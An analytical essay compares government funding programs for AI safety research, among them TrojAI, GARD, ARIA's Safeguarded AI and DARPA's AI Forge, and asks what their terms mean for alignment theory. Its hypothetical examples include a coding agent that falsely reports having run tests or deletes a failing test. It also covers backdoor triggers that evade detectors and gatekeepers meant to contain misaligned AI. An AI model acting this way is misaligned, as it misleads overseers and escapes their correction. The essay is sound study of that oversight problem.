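*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* gives one likely reason for the differences, which is that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people verify the answer. An inspector with a heatmap can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a defect. An engineer who receives several thousand lines of code from an AI system can't check it as easily. An explanation would help her if it pointed to something she could check, but a merely persuasive one could make her more likely to run unsafe code.

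The program's most durable tool appears to be the Explainable AI Toolkit, which includes software for making heatmaps. Kitware, a company in the program, says it built the first version during a one-year follow-on project. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to keep developing it and another toolkit for the Pentagon's AI testing program. By the company's account, the toolkit passes the test of application, but it mainly serves systems that analyze images.

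Alignment researchers mostly took interpretability in another direction, studying models' internals for other researchers. DARPA's early plans included linking parts of a neural network to concepts people recognize, a goal similar to later hopes for sparse autoencoders. But that method was developed mainly through work in neuroscience, academic machine learning and AI companies. The program's emphasis on users may still prove useful, because researchers will need to know whether a given explanation helps an overseer catch a model's mistakes, even if they disagree about how fully anyone can understand the model.

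### Did success depend on mature science?

The table compares what was known when each program began with what the program left behind.

| Program | Science at the start | Strongest result | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS | A proved kernel and a proved compiler | Expert attackers failed to break into the vehicles | Open-source software, with the kernel adopted in industry |
| GARD | Many attacks and defenses, no general theory | A testbed and a mature toolbox | Tools transferred to the Pentagon |
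| TrojAI | A research field in its infancy | Near-perfect detection of strong triggers in small language models | Datasets, a leaderboard and evidence of where detectors fail |
| Explainable AI | Promising techniques, little evidence about users | Explanations that helped users in some studies | A toolkit, mainly for image systems |

Of these programs, HACMS had the most mature science and the most convincing success. GARD had no general theory to apply, and its lasting products are ways of testing defenses. So far, these results support funding prototypes only after the theory is ready.

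TrojAI is a partial exception. Its researchers started with little to build on, but within about four years they could reliably detect some kinds of trigger. Like HACMS, the program had a clear test that the teams didn't grade themselves. A red team attacked the HACMS vehicles, and the TrojAI evaluators knew which models they had tampered with. A good test may therefore let a program make progress before a theory exists. Chen and colleagues found the same when AI agents reduced alignment failures that already had benchmarks.

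Without a theory, however, nobody could say in advance which new models the detectors would work on. After a perfect score in one round, only a further experiment showed that weaker triggers could defeat some of the detectors. The HACMS researchers could say much more precisely what their proofs covered, and the results of the red team's attacks were consistent with this.

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits technologies at the start of an S-curve. Verified software was near the start of its curve as a practical technology, but the theory behind it was decades old, and a working kernel already existed. Alignment has no close counterpart to that theory and kernel. The prover-estimator theorem is roughly the right kind of result, but nobody has shown that training real models meets its assumptions. A HACMS-style program on debate would have to settle that question while building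 the demonstration.

A weakness of this comparison is that science tends to look mature in hindsight if a program succeeded. That mistake is somewhat less likely here because Fisher and colleagues say that DARPA considered seL4 and CompCert before it funded HACMS, and DARPA described the lack of theory when it set up GARD.

The programs' goals also differed greatly in difficulty. HACMS excluded physical attacks and hardware faults, and its researchers proved a limited set of properties. GARD was meant to produce defenses against broad categories of attack on almost any machine-learning system. If DARPA had asked for protection against one well-defined kind of manipulation, GARD might look more successful today, even if the science had been the same.

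Most of these accounts come from people with a stake in the result. HACMS's managers described their own program, TrojAI's teams wrote the chapters about their own methods, and Kitware sells services based on its toolkit. The test results deserve more confidence than the claims of wider impact, because results from red teams and hidden test sets are hard to dispute. TrojAI's final report is also unusually frank about what didn't work.

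Four programs are too few to separate the effects of mature theory, clear tests and modest goals, and all four served American defense or intelligence agencies. None had a comparison group that received the same money without the deadlines. HACMS had the strongest case for funding before it started, so researchers might have put verified software into helicopters without the program, but later.

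## Safeguarded AI: a British program that rewrote its own goals

HACMS used proofs to protect software that people had written. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder modeled on ARPA, began trying to do something similar for AI systems that act in the physical world. Its £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, pays mathematicians to develop theory but also aims to produce working demonstrations by the end of 2027. ARIA has since canceled one of the program's three parts and redirected another to a different problem.

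### The original plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the program's plan. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", was its first director. He objected that tests of an AI model cover only a finite set of questions, while its users can always think of others. He wanted a guarantee that covered every situation the system might plausibly meet.

Balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid was one of his possible uses. Making an AI system safe enough for that job would take four steps:

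1. Engineers, with help from AI assistants, write a world model. This is a mathematical description of the grid that predicts what will happen when a controller acts on it, in a form that people can audit.
2. They write a safety specification. It might say that the AI must have less than a one-in-a-million chance each year of injuring somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
3. An AI system proposes a controller and searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the world model.
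4. A simple program checks the proof. The controller goes into use only if the proof is valid.

Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". It could also check individual actions while the system ran. A monitor would compare the real grid with the model and hand control to a more cautious backup if the two diverged.

Nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. The paper describes the wider family of methods to which the plan belongs.

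Each of the program's three technical areas addressed a doubt about the plan. Some people thought nobody could write down what safety means in the real world, so the first area, Scaffolding, would build a language and software that experts could use to model their own systems without being mathematicians. Others expected a provably safe AI to perform too badly to compete, so the second area, Machine Learning, would use simulation to train a controller that had proven limits on its risk and still outperformed ordinary controllers. The third area, Applications, would show that there was demand for such a system by getting an organization to keep one in everyday use.

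The theorists had unusual freedom for a program with an end date. Dalrymple expected them to switch problems every quarter, or even every month, as they learned. He planned to judge them largely by how much other participants built on their work. But they also had a joint deliverable, which ARIA's *Funded projects* describes as a "dissertation-length" definition of the modeling languages.

The programmers who had to turn this definition into software would soon find out if a computer couldn't work with it, but they would be less likely to notice if it left out some kind of danger.

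The demonstrations served a larger aim, which was to get governments and companies to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with guarantees like these. Dalrymple described their choice as a game. He guessed that people then expected the safe route to take 30 years and earn 3% of the profit that unrestricted AI would, which gave them no reason to cooperate. If a successful program convinced them that it would take 13 years and earn 6%, cooperation could become rational. The numbers were only illustrative, but the program's largest intended effect was to change informed opinion.

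### What a proof about a model is worth

Dalrymple and Skalse had 15 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their paper compares testing AI without theory to building bridges in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new American bridges fell down within ten years. A better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% a decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verification methods from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for a person to read. They say strong guarantees need level 8 or above. Even in its original form, Safeguarded AI was also willing to fund level 7, below the standard its director had helped to set. At level 7, an estimate of the risk is certain to become correct only with unlimited computing time.

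Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main objection is that a proof covers only a model of the world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This covered bugs in the code, but it didn't rule out a faulty transistor or guarantee a safe landing. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of a Mars mission's risk of failure.

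Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least writes them down. It can also allow for its own mistakes. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. A system that is provably safe in the model for n steps will then be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. This supports Dickson's claim that any guarantees will cover only short periods.

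Nora Ammann, a co-author who later took over the program, thinks guarantees that cover a short period could be enough. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, she describes a system with an advanced controller and a cautious backup. The proof only has to show that, over the next two steps or so, the backup could still return the system to safety. Without that proof, the backup takes over. This is a good answer for a power grid with a reliable backup, but many uses of AI have no such backup.

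The two sides also disagree about how detailed a world model must be. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that a model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, it could reject any virus with a protein that might let the virus enter a human cell. That test would block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

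Ammann's test seems much more practical than Dickson's, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions gene editing, which could put dangerous DNA into a cell without a virus having to get in by itself, so a modeler who forgets that route can prove that a dangerous sequence is safe.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, put the general complaint more bluntly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather researchers spent the time studying specific threats directly.

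Moving a problem can still help if it becomes easier. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, a model of a power grid might be easier to understand than the neural network controlling the grid, which would let a funder avoid some of the difficulties of interpretability. The advantage disappears if the model has to predict how people will react to a chatbot. Ammann accepts this and doesn't recommend the approach for making chatbots safe. She also says that, for a very advanced AI, the approach is meant to contain a misaligned system while people use its answers, not to shape the system's goals.

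Learned world models that people can verify are still mostly an aspiration. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls them a "vision", though it cites early successes, including learned world models whose error can be measured.

Both critics were more favorable to verified software. Dickson thought it worth developing further for powerful AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favored using AI to write it, but warned that it was no substitute for working on AI safety.

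### The canceled competition

ARIA planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the program's budget, to a single nonprofit for the Machine Learning area. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. ARIA's call for those proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is dated 25 June.

By then Dalrymple was losing confidence in the idea. In an interview published that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. He told two colleagues that ARIA was more likely than not to choose no team.

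One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. The agency was designed to let directors change course, but Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the process so late, when applications were about to close.

His forecast has held up well for finding proofs. The AI systems that proved the mathematical conjectures of late 2026 ran on models that ARIA hadn't paid for. But the canceled phase was also meant to train neural networks that are easy to verify, and a model that proves theorems well doesn't automatically provide such networks.

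In the November interview, ARIA said its belief in the program's vision had not changed. Six months later, the revised plan gave a second reason for the change. Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would work on making society more resilient instead. This was a bigger retreat than canceling the competition, because the original demonstrations were meant to help bring about that agreement.

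ARIA's program web page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that the applications work had also relied on the possibility that developers wouldn't make high-risk AI openly available, which rapid progress had disproved. A gatekeeper protects much less if people can get the same abilities from a model without one.

### The program after May 2026

ARIA put the £18 million into tools and theory. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids, and chose cybersecurity as the first use of the tools.

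| | 2024 plan | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and theory | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | A broader toolkit, designed for large numbers of AI agents |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one nonprofit | Canceled |
| Applications | Grids, supply chains, clinical trials and other physical systems | Security-critical software first, physical systems later |
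| Wider aim | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that is harder to attack or disrupt |
| Success by the end | A demonstration in at least one field, with a potential value of billions of pounds | Convincing demonstrations on important systems, and the toolkit behind them |

Dalrymple had already suggested a verified firewall as a first project. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once had dedicated wires but now often send data over the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also liked that software projects give much faster feedback than physical systems do.

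The new work closely resembles HACMS. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offers £20 million for cybersecurity, split among three to six teams that get about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. Each team must build software fit for real use and prove its main security properties, and a separate red team will attack the results. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, far shorter than the phases of HACMS, because ARIA is betting that AI can do most of the slow work of proof.

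By May 2026 Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as the program's director, and Dalrymple had become its technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the program since before it began, so ARIA lost little knowledge. Kathleen Fisher, who once led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive. Her background may have made cybersecurity an easier choice, although Dalrymple had proposed the firewall before she arrived.

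Ammann names three ways the program could have an effect. Its demonstrations could be useful in themselves, other people could build on its free tools, and the results could change what experts think is possible. These are close to the three tests of useful alignment research, except that a demonstration can be useful without helping with alignment. A verified firewall, for example, is ordinary software even if an AI wrote it, and verifying it wouldn't show whether that AI was aligned.

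### Results by late 2026

The program has funded many projects but produced little that outsiders can use to judge its main idea. ARIA lists 22 theory projects under *Safeguarded AI*, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe how systems fit together. By September 2026, at least 11 were still running and at least seven had closed, perhaps only because their contracts had ended. The closed projects included Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which was among the closest to alignment theory. ARIA still described the joint definition of the languages as an intended output.

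Some of the theorists are building on one another's work. In April 2026, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead separate projects, published a paper on Lyapunov functions, which are compact certificates that a system will remain stable. The paper deals with combining certificates for different parts of a system. That would matter for a large grid, where it may be impossible to prove in one step that the whole grid is stable.

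In one application project, a team led by the startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains. The team built mathematical models of their processes and is now working with companies to develop AI tools. The interviews should help the team choose a problem that somebody wants solved, but they aren't evidence that a gatekeeper works. ARIA let this and the other early application projects finish, and said it might extend a few of them.

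The first cybersecurity competition closed on 1 July 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). In early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* still said the winners would be announced "in the coming months" and invited more teams to apply at any time. That leaves roughly a year to build, attack and improve the software before the program is due to end.

### Was the change good for foundational research?

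There is a strong case that ARIA's flexibility helped. The theorists kept their contracts, money and objectives, and the wider tooling effort gained £18 million. If Dalrymple had signed a contract with the nonprofit a year earlier, the nonprofit might have spent the money reproducing abilities that AI companies were about to release. A Convergence Accelerator team in the same position would still have had to deliver the prototype it had promised its reviewers.

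The savings are easy to exaggerate, though. Dalrymple already expected to choose nobody, so an ordinary stage gate would probably have saved the £18 million too, a few months later. The ARPA model added the power to move the money to theory and tools immediately, without designing a new program and asking for a new budget.

The teams that had applied had spent months on proposals for an award that no longer existed, and teams hoping for a second round of physical applications lost their chance. Under Manso's model, these losses could discourage risky work later if researchers come to see the later phases of an ARIA program as uncertain.

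The case against the change is that ARIA protected the theorists' funding but gave up much of the reason for their work. The program began as an attempt to show how to govern AI systems more capable than people. Its next demonstrations will be of secure software, which has obvious customers and which engineers can already verify on a small scale. The critics of guaranteed safe AI already thought this kind of verification was feasible.

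Incentives may have contributed to this. In its first cybersecurity call, ARIA said it would judge applicants partly on whether they could carry their work toward large-scale deployment. That criterion favors teams with a product and a customer, as the Convergence Accelerator's rules did. Dalrymple's preference for fast feedback also makes more sense in a program that ends in 2027 than in one with another decade to run.

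But deadlines probably weren't the main cause, because a director with unlimited time would still have had to respond to faster AI progress and fading hopes of an international agreement. Secure software could also help with advanced AI by making power grids harder for a rogue system to attack, or by confining a model more reliably. ARIA plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve, although any large project may have to wait for a successor program.

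The harder problem is that the new plan relies on AI agents to write most of the software and proofs. If an agent leaves something out of a specification, a proof checker won't detect it. Ammann therefore wants people to audit the specifications, and the program is developing tools to help them. Her open questions include how well alignment methods will keep working as AI improves and whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable" through 2030. Safeguarded AI set out to make powerful AI safe to use even if nobody could align it, but it now depends partly on other researchers' success in aligning it.

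## What the programs of 2025 and 2026 ask of alignment researchers

Some of those other researchers may soon work under AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF launched in June 2026. It pays American universities for research on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (keeping an AI system working while someone deliberately attacks it). DARPA's report *AI Forge*, which sets out the program's research agenda, describes control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is nearly a definition of alignment.

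DARPA doesn't appear to have announced any awards by early December 2026, so nobody can judge the program by its results yet. But its public terms show fairly clearly what kinds of work it can fund.

### From a five-page abstract to a demonstration

A university first joins the program's forum. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a guide from the company that runs the program's online platform, listed 129 participating institutions in late August. When a call opens, each university may submit one abstract of up to five pages on one research challenge. If a university submits several, reviewers read only the first one that follows the rules.

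Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum, passes the abstracts to a governing council led by DARPA and NSF. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and chooses the winners. Riverside then negotiates a contract with each winning university. The team has 12 months to do the research and demonstrates its results to the council at the end.

Because each university can submit only one abstract, the university does part of the selection itself. A large computer science department might have ten groups with a suitable idea, and an administrator who knows little about alignment may have to choose between them. The safe choice is the group with the longest record and the most finished plan. A theorist with a strange idea could lose to a colleague before DARPA sees either proposal.

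The funding is generous for a single year. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities in June, put the expected cost of a project at $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first call capped each project at $1.5 million, including overhead, which the university keeps for buildings and administration. If the university adds 50% to direct costs, about $1 million is left for the team. Computing comes on top of this, because teams estimate their needs separately and leave cloud costs out of the main budget.

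Time is scarcer. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of the year on the project, or about two and a half months, so postdocs and students will do most of the work. A team doesn't have to name them in its abstract, but if it waits until it wins to start hiring, it could lose a third of the year. Groups that already have people and software will find the schedule much easier.

DARPA could probably give researchers more time at little cost. Under the formula that Myers and Tham fitted to professors' survey answers, a researcher would value a two-year award of about $1.26 million as much as a one-year award of $1.5 million. This extrapolates a little, since no grant in the survey was shorter than two years. The postdocs who do the work also tend to have less job security than professors, so they might give up more than $240,000 for a second year.

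The rules also exclude many alignment researchers. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and its leaders must be citizens or permanent residents. A nonprofit such as Resolution could take part only as a partner, with Riverside's approval.

AI Forge teams should release what they produce under a permissive open-source license. This requirement clearly helps foundational work, because other researchers can use the results without asking. NSF's Tech Accelerators, launched a month earlier, count patents and pilots instead of publications, but an AI Forge team doesn't need to find a customer before its results count.

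### What a team could deliver in a year

DARPA's report lists 15 challenges, five in each research area. Eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies helped choose them at a workshop in January 2026. Each challenge has a "driving question," and applicants choose the method, an approach that the Air Force's experience with open competitions supports.

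In the first interpretability challenge, DARPA wants to know which mechanisms produce a model's decisions, how they will behave under stress and how they change while the model is in use. The stated aim is a "broadly applicable causal science of model behavior". Many current methods can show that some part of a model's internal activity tends to accompany a decision, which doesn't establish that the activity causes it.

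No team will produce that in 12 months, given the zero scores Gao reports on the strictest measures. But a team could make progress on one behavior in one model. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that it has run its tests when it hasn't. Researchers could look for the components behind the false reports and switch them off to see whether the reports stop. They could then write down how they expect the agent to act in unfamiliar situations, such as a longer task or a missing file, before checking what it does.

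If most of the predictions came true, the team would have a partial method that other researchers could try on other behaviors. The team might have to use a less capable model, though. The first cycle offers models and computing through the cloud, and credits for a company's leading model normally let researchers send prompts and read answers but not examine the model's internals.

Another challenge under interpretability is how people can evaluate an AI system's scientific work when the system has more knowledge than they do. The software engineer faces the same problem, but with code instead of a chemical theory or a proposed experiment. DARPA lists scalable oversight, automated judges, and ways to test whether those judges are reliable among the methods that need to improve.

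A team with one year could build on the debate experiment by Elasky and colleagues, using harder material than answers that software can check. It might collect published studies with errors that other scientists later confirmed, hide the corrections, and measure how many errors a weak judge finds with and without a critic's help.

That would also be a partial method, because the team would know the right answers in advance. To learn whether it works when nobody knows the answer, the team might have to wait for a laboratory to test the AI's prediction. DARPA acknowledges that success in science can depend on "delayed validation", and the delay could easily outlast the award.

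A demonstration would be much easier to finish on time. DARPA wants "traceable evidence packages", which record how an AI system reached a result and combine the judgments of people and AI evaluators. A team could write software to assemble these packages within months, but if the evaluators share a blind spot, the package will only document their mistake.

A third challenge, verifiable steerability, belongs to the control part of the program, which covers how people set limits on AI systems and correct them. DARPA wants models that detect when a task is beyond their abilities and request human guidance when the stakes are high.

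In a successful demonstration, a model might start by getting 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. After new training, it refers the 100 most doubtful decisions to a person, including 40 of the 50 it would have gotten wrong. The model now makes 10 errors in the 900 decisions it handles alone, so its error rate has fallen from 5% to about 1.1%.

But the model was confident about the 10 remaining errors, and those may be the ones that matter for alignment. DARPA's report attributes many AI failures to training objectives that don't capture what people want, or to behavior that worked in training but fails in a new situation. A model can fail in either way without being uncertain. For example, a coding agent that has learned to make tests pass by any means might confidently delete a failing test.

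A year is therefore enough to show that a model can ask for help in situations its trainers thought of. It is probably too short to produce what DARPA ultimately wants, verifiable evidence that the model follows its operator's intent, so most teams would have only a demonstration to offer on this part of the challenge.

Researchers could still deliver a useful negative result. They could train small models to pursue the wrong goal, then check whether any measure of uncertainty identifies these models. If none did, that would be a good reason to doubt an idea that DARPA treats as central to steerability.

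GovSignals lists no review between the program's award and its final demonstration, so a team whose idea fails in the fifth month could use the remaining seven months to find out why. By contrast, a Convergence Accelerator team in Phase 2 had to satisfy a panel after its first year to continue for a second.

The pressure comes at the end of the first year instead, because the program promises no second year and a team that wants one has a reason to show the council something that works. Short contracts have this weakness in Manso's model, however relaxed each one is.

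### How foundational is it?

DARPA says AI Forge supports "forward-looking foundational research", and NSF uses the same phrase. The description is reasonable, since a causal account of why a model acts as it does would be foundational, and the companies may not pay for it. In its launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA argues that many national security problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. If so, the program meets one of Azoulay and colleagues' conditions for the ARPA model, which is that good ideas go unfunded without help.

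The request for information also calls the research "fundamental", which can mislead readers. Under a federal policy dating from 1985, fundamental research means basic or applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to secret or proprietary work. GovSignals tells foreign researchers to enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level on their Pitch Day form. A team can therefore expect to publish, but it can't infer from the term how long it can spend on a theory.

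Openness still matters a great deal. Defense agencies could have kept this research secret, and alignment researchers elsewhere would then have learned nothing from it.

Other parts of the program point toward tools and adoption. DARPA hypothesizes that research in these areas can speed up the use of AI innovations by industry and federal agencies. In its report, it promises to measure success by new techniques and by a lasting partnership with shared tools, standards and benchmarks. The request for information asked universities for evidence that their technology had gone into use, and asked whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days. *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), a set of slides by program manager Matthew Marge, includes a diagram of the forum that lists "demos", "prototypes" and "transition targets".

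None of these terms rules out a theorem, but a theorist would have to work out what to demonstrate, and a reviewer choosing between two good abstracts might prefer the one that promises working software.

GARD is a worrying precedent. DARPA wanted theoretical foundations from that program too, but after about four years the program had mostly produced tools. AI Forge gives each team about a year.

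DARPA can put theory on a schedule. CLARA, another of its 2026 programs, aims to combine machine learning with rule-based reasoning. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, the first phase covers initial theory as well as experiments and benchmarks, and teams can earn milestone payments for both reports and demonstrations. A similar rule in AI Forge would let a proof or a well-argued definition count as a team's final deliverable.

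### The second list of challenges

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the second list, which has nine challenges instead of the original 15. The new list also adds a fourth area, AI Assurance, which concerns whether people can justify continued trust in a system as conditions change.

Much of the alignment work remains. Steerability has kept almost the same name. The challenge on checking science beyond human expertise has moved from interpretability to assurance. The control area now includes AI systems that carry out research and development themselves, a sensible addition given how much research AI did in 2026.

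Interpretability has changed most, going from five challenges to two. One is to predict failures as they emerge, and the other is to establish what caused them. The guiding question for both is whether people can detect a failure early enough to act, and can then explain and correct it. This is more practical than asking for a causal science of model behavior, although a team may need some of that science to answer the question.

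AI Forge revises its challenges frequently and can drop one within six months, before it has committed money to the next set of teams. This protects it from paying for work on an outdated problem. ARIA had to cancel a competition to avoid that.

For researchers, the same rule makes it risky to plan ahead. A 12-month project will outlast at least one version of the list. To continue, a team has to find a challenge in a later version that fits its work, and then probably win its university's single place again. Someone with a five-year plan for a theory of honest AI could need five awards in a row. The first revision is mildly encouraging, since it changed the headings more than the underlying problems.

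GovSignals expects a new call about every six months, so teams that lose can try again soon. The first cycle has closed, but the platform showed no active projects in late August and the program's web page lists no winners. If the first projects start around the end of 2026, the council will see their demonstrations about a year later.

### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute took a different approach with the Alignment Project, which it launched in 2025 with a group of companies, charities and other governments. The UK government says the fund's first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was around £450,000. The topics include several branches of theory, so a researcher can apply with a plan to prove a theoretical result.

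The fund can also look for talent more widely than AI Forge can. According to the UK government's February 2026 announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first grants went to teams in eight countries. The fund's advisory board includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the theorist Shafi Goldwasser, who can recognize a good theorem without seeing a prototype.

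Grant holders can also get computing power, as well as regular advice from one of the institute's alignment researchers. This resembles the arrangement that Project Hindsight found behind the most useful military science. The adviser could judge a failed project more fairly than a panel that sees only a final demonstration.

Companies have some influence over both programs. They helped write AI Forge's challenges, and OpenAI alone put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the field needs independent teams that test different assumptions. It would be a good sign if some grants led to results the companies found unwelcome.

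The Alignment Project isn't purely academic either, since it offers to connect teams with private investors who want to fund commercial alignment products. Neither the overview on its website nor the February announcement says how long the grants last or what reports researchers must submit. The fund is clearly more open to theory than AI Forge, but it may not give researchers more time to produce results. The first projects are less than a year old, so it is early to look for results.

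The fund's main weakness so far is that researchers can't rely on it. In February the government said a second round would open in the summer. The fund later said on its website that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A theorist who had spent the spring preparing a proposal would have had nowhere to send it. AI Forge's awards are short, but its managers have said when to expect the next call.

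The institute also has a Challenge Fund, which reimburses teams against milestone reports. A university can easily spend its own money first, but a small nonprofit with little in the bank may not be able to. But because the milestones are reports, a team can write that an approach failed and explain why, and a sensible reviewer would still approve the payment.

NSF has also funded this kind of research through more conventional grants, under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. As with most NSF research grants, the researchers report on their progress and publish what they find, but don't have to give a pitch or a final demonstration. These grants would be a natural comparison group for AI Forge, because NSF helps run both programs and many of the same universities could apply to either.

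The table sets AI Forge and the Alignment Project beside the Convergence Accelerator and the cybersecurity call from ARIA's Safeguarded AI program.

| | AI Forge, first cycle | Alignment Project, first round | Safeguarded AI, cybersecurity call | Convergence Accelerator, 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 months | Not in the announcement | Eight-week sprints, in a program that ends in 2027 | 9 months, then 24 |
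| Money per team | Up to $1.5 million, plus computing | £50,000 to £1 million, with computing available | About £2.5 million to £3.5 million | Up to $750,000, then up to $5 million |
| Gates | Abstract and Pitch Day; none listed during the award | Application; no later gate in the announcement | Competitive application; a red team attacks the results | Pitch after Phase 1, review after a further 12 months |
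| Partners | Optional, with approval | Advice from the institute's researchers | A separate red team | Required from outside universities |
| Required output | A demonstration, with open-source results | No prototype mentioned | Software fit for real use, with proofs of its main security properties | A working prototype and a plan to continue without NSF |

The prover-estimator theorem is an example of alignment theory that these terms could affect. The work would have fitted the Alignment Project's topics well. Under AI Forge, the team would have needed something to demonstrate after 12 months, and its award could easily have ended before anyone noticed the faulty definition in the first version.
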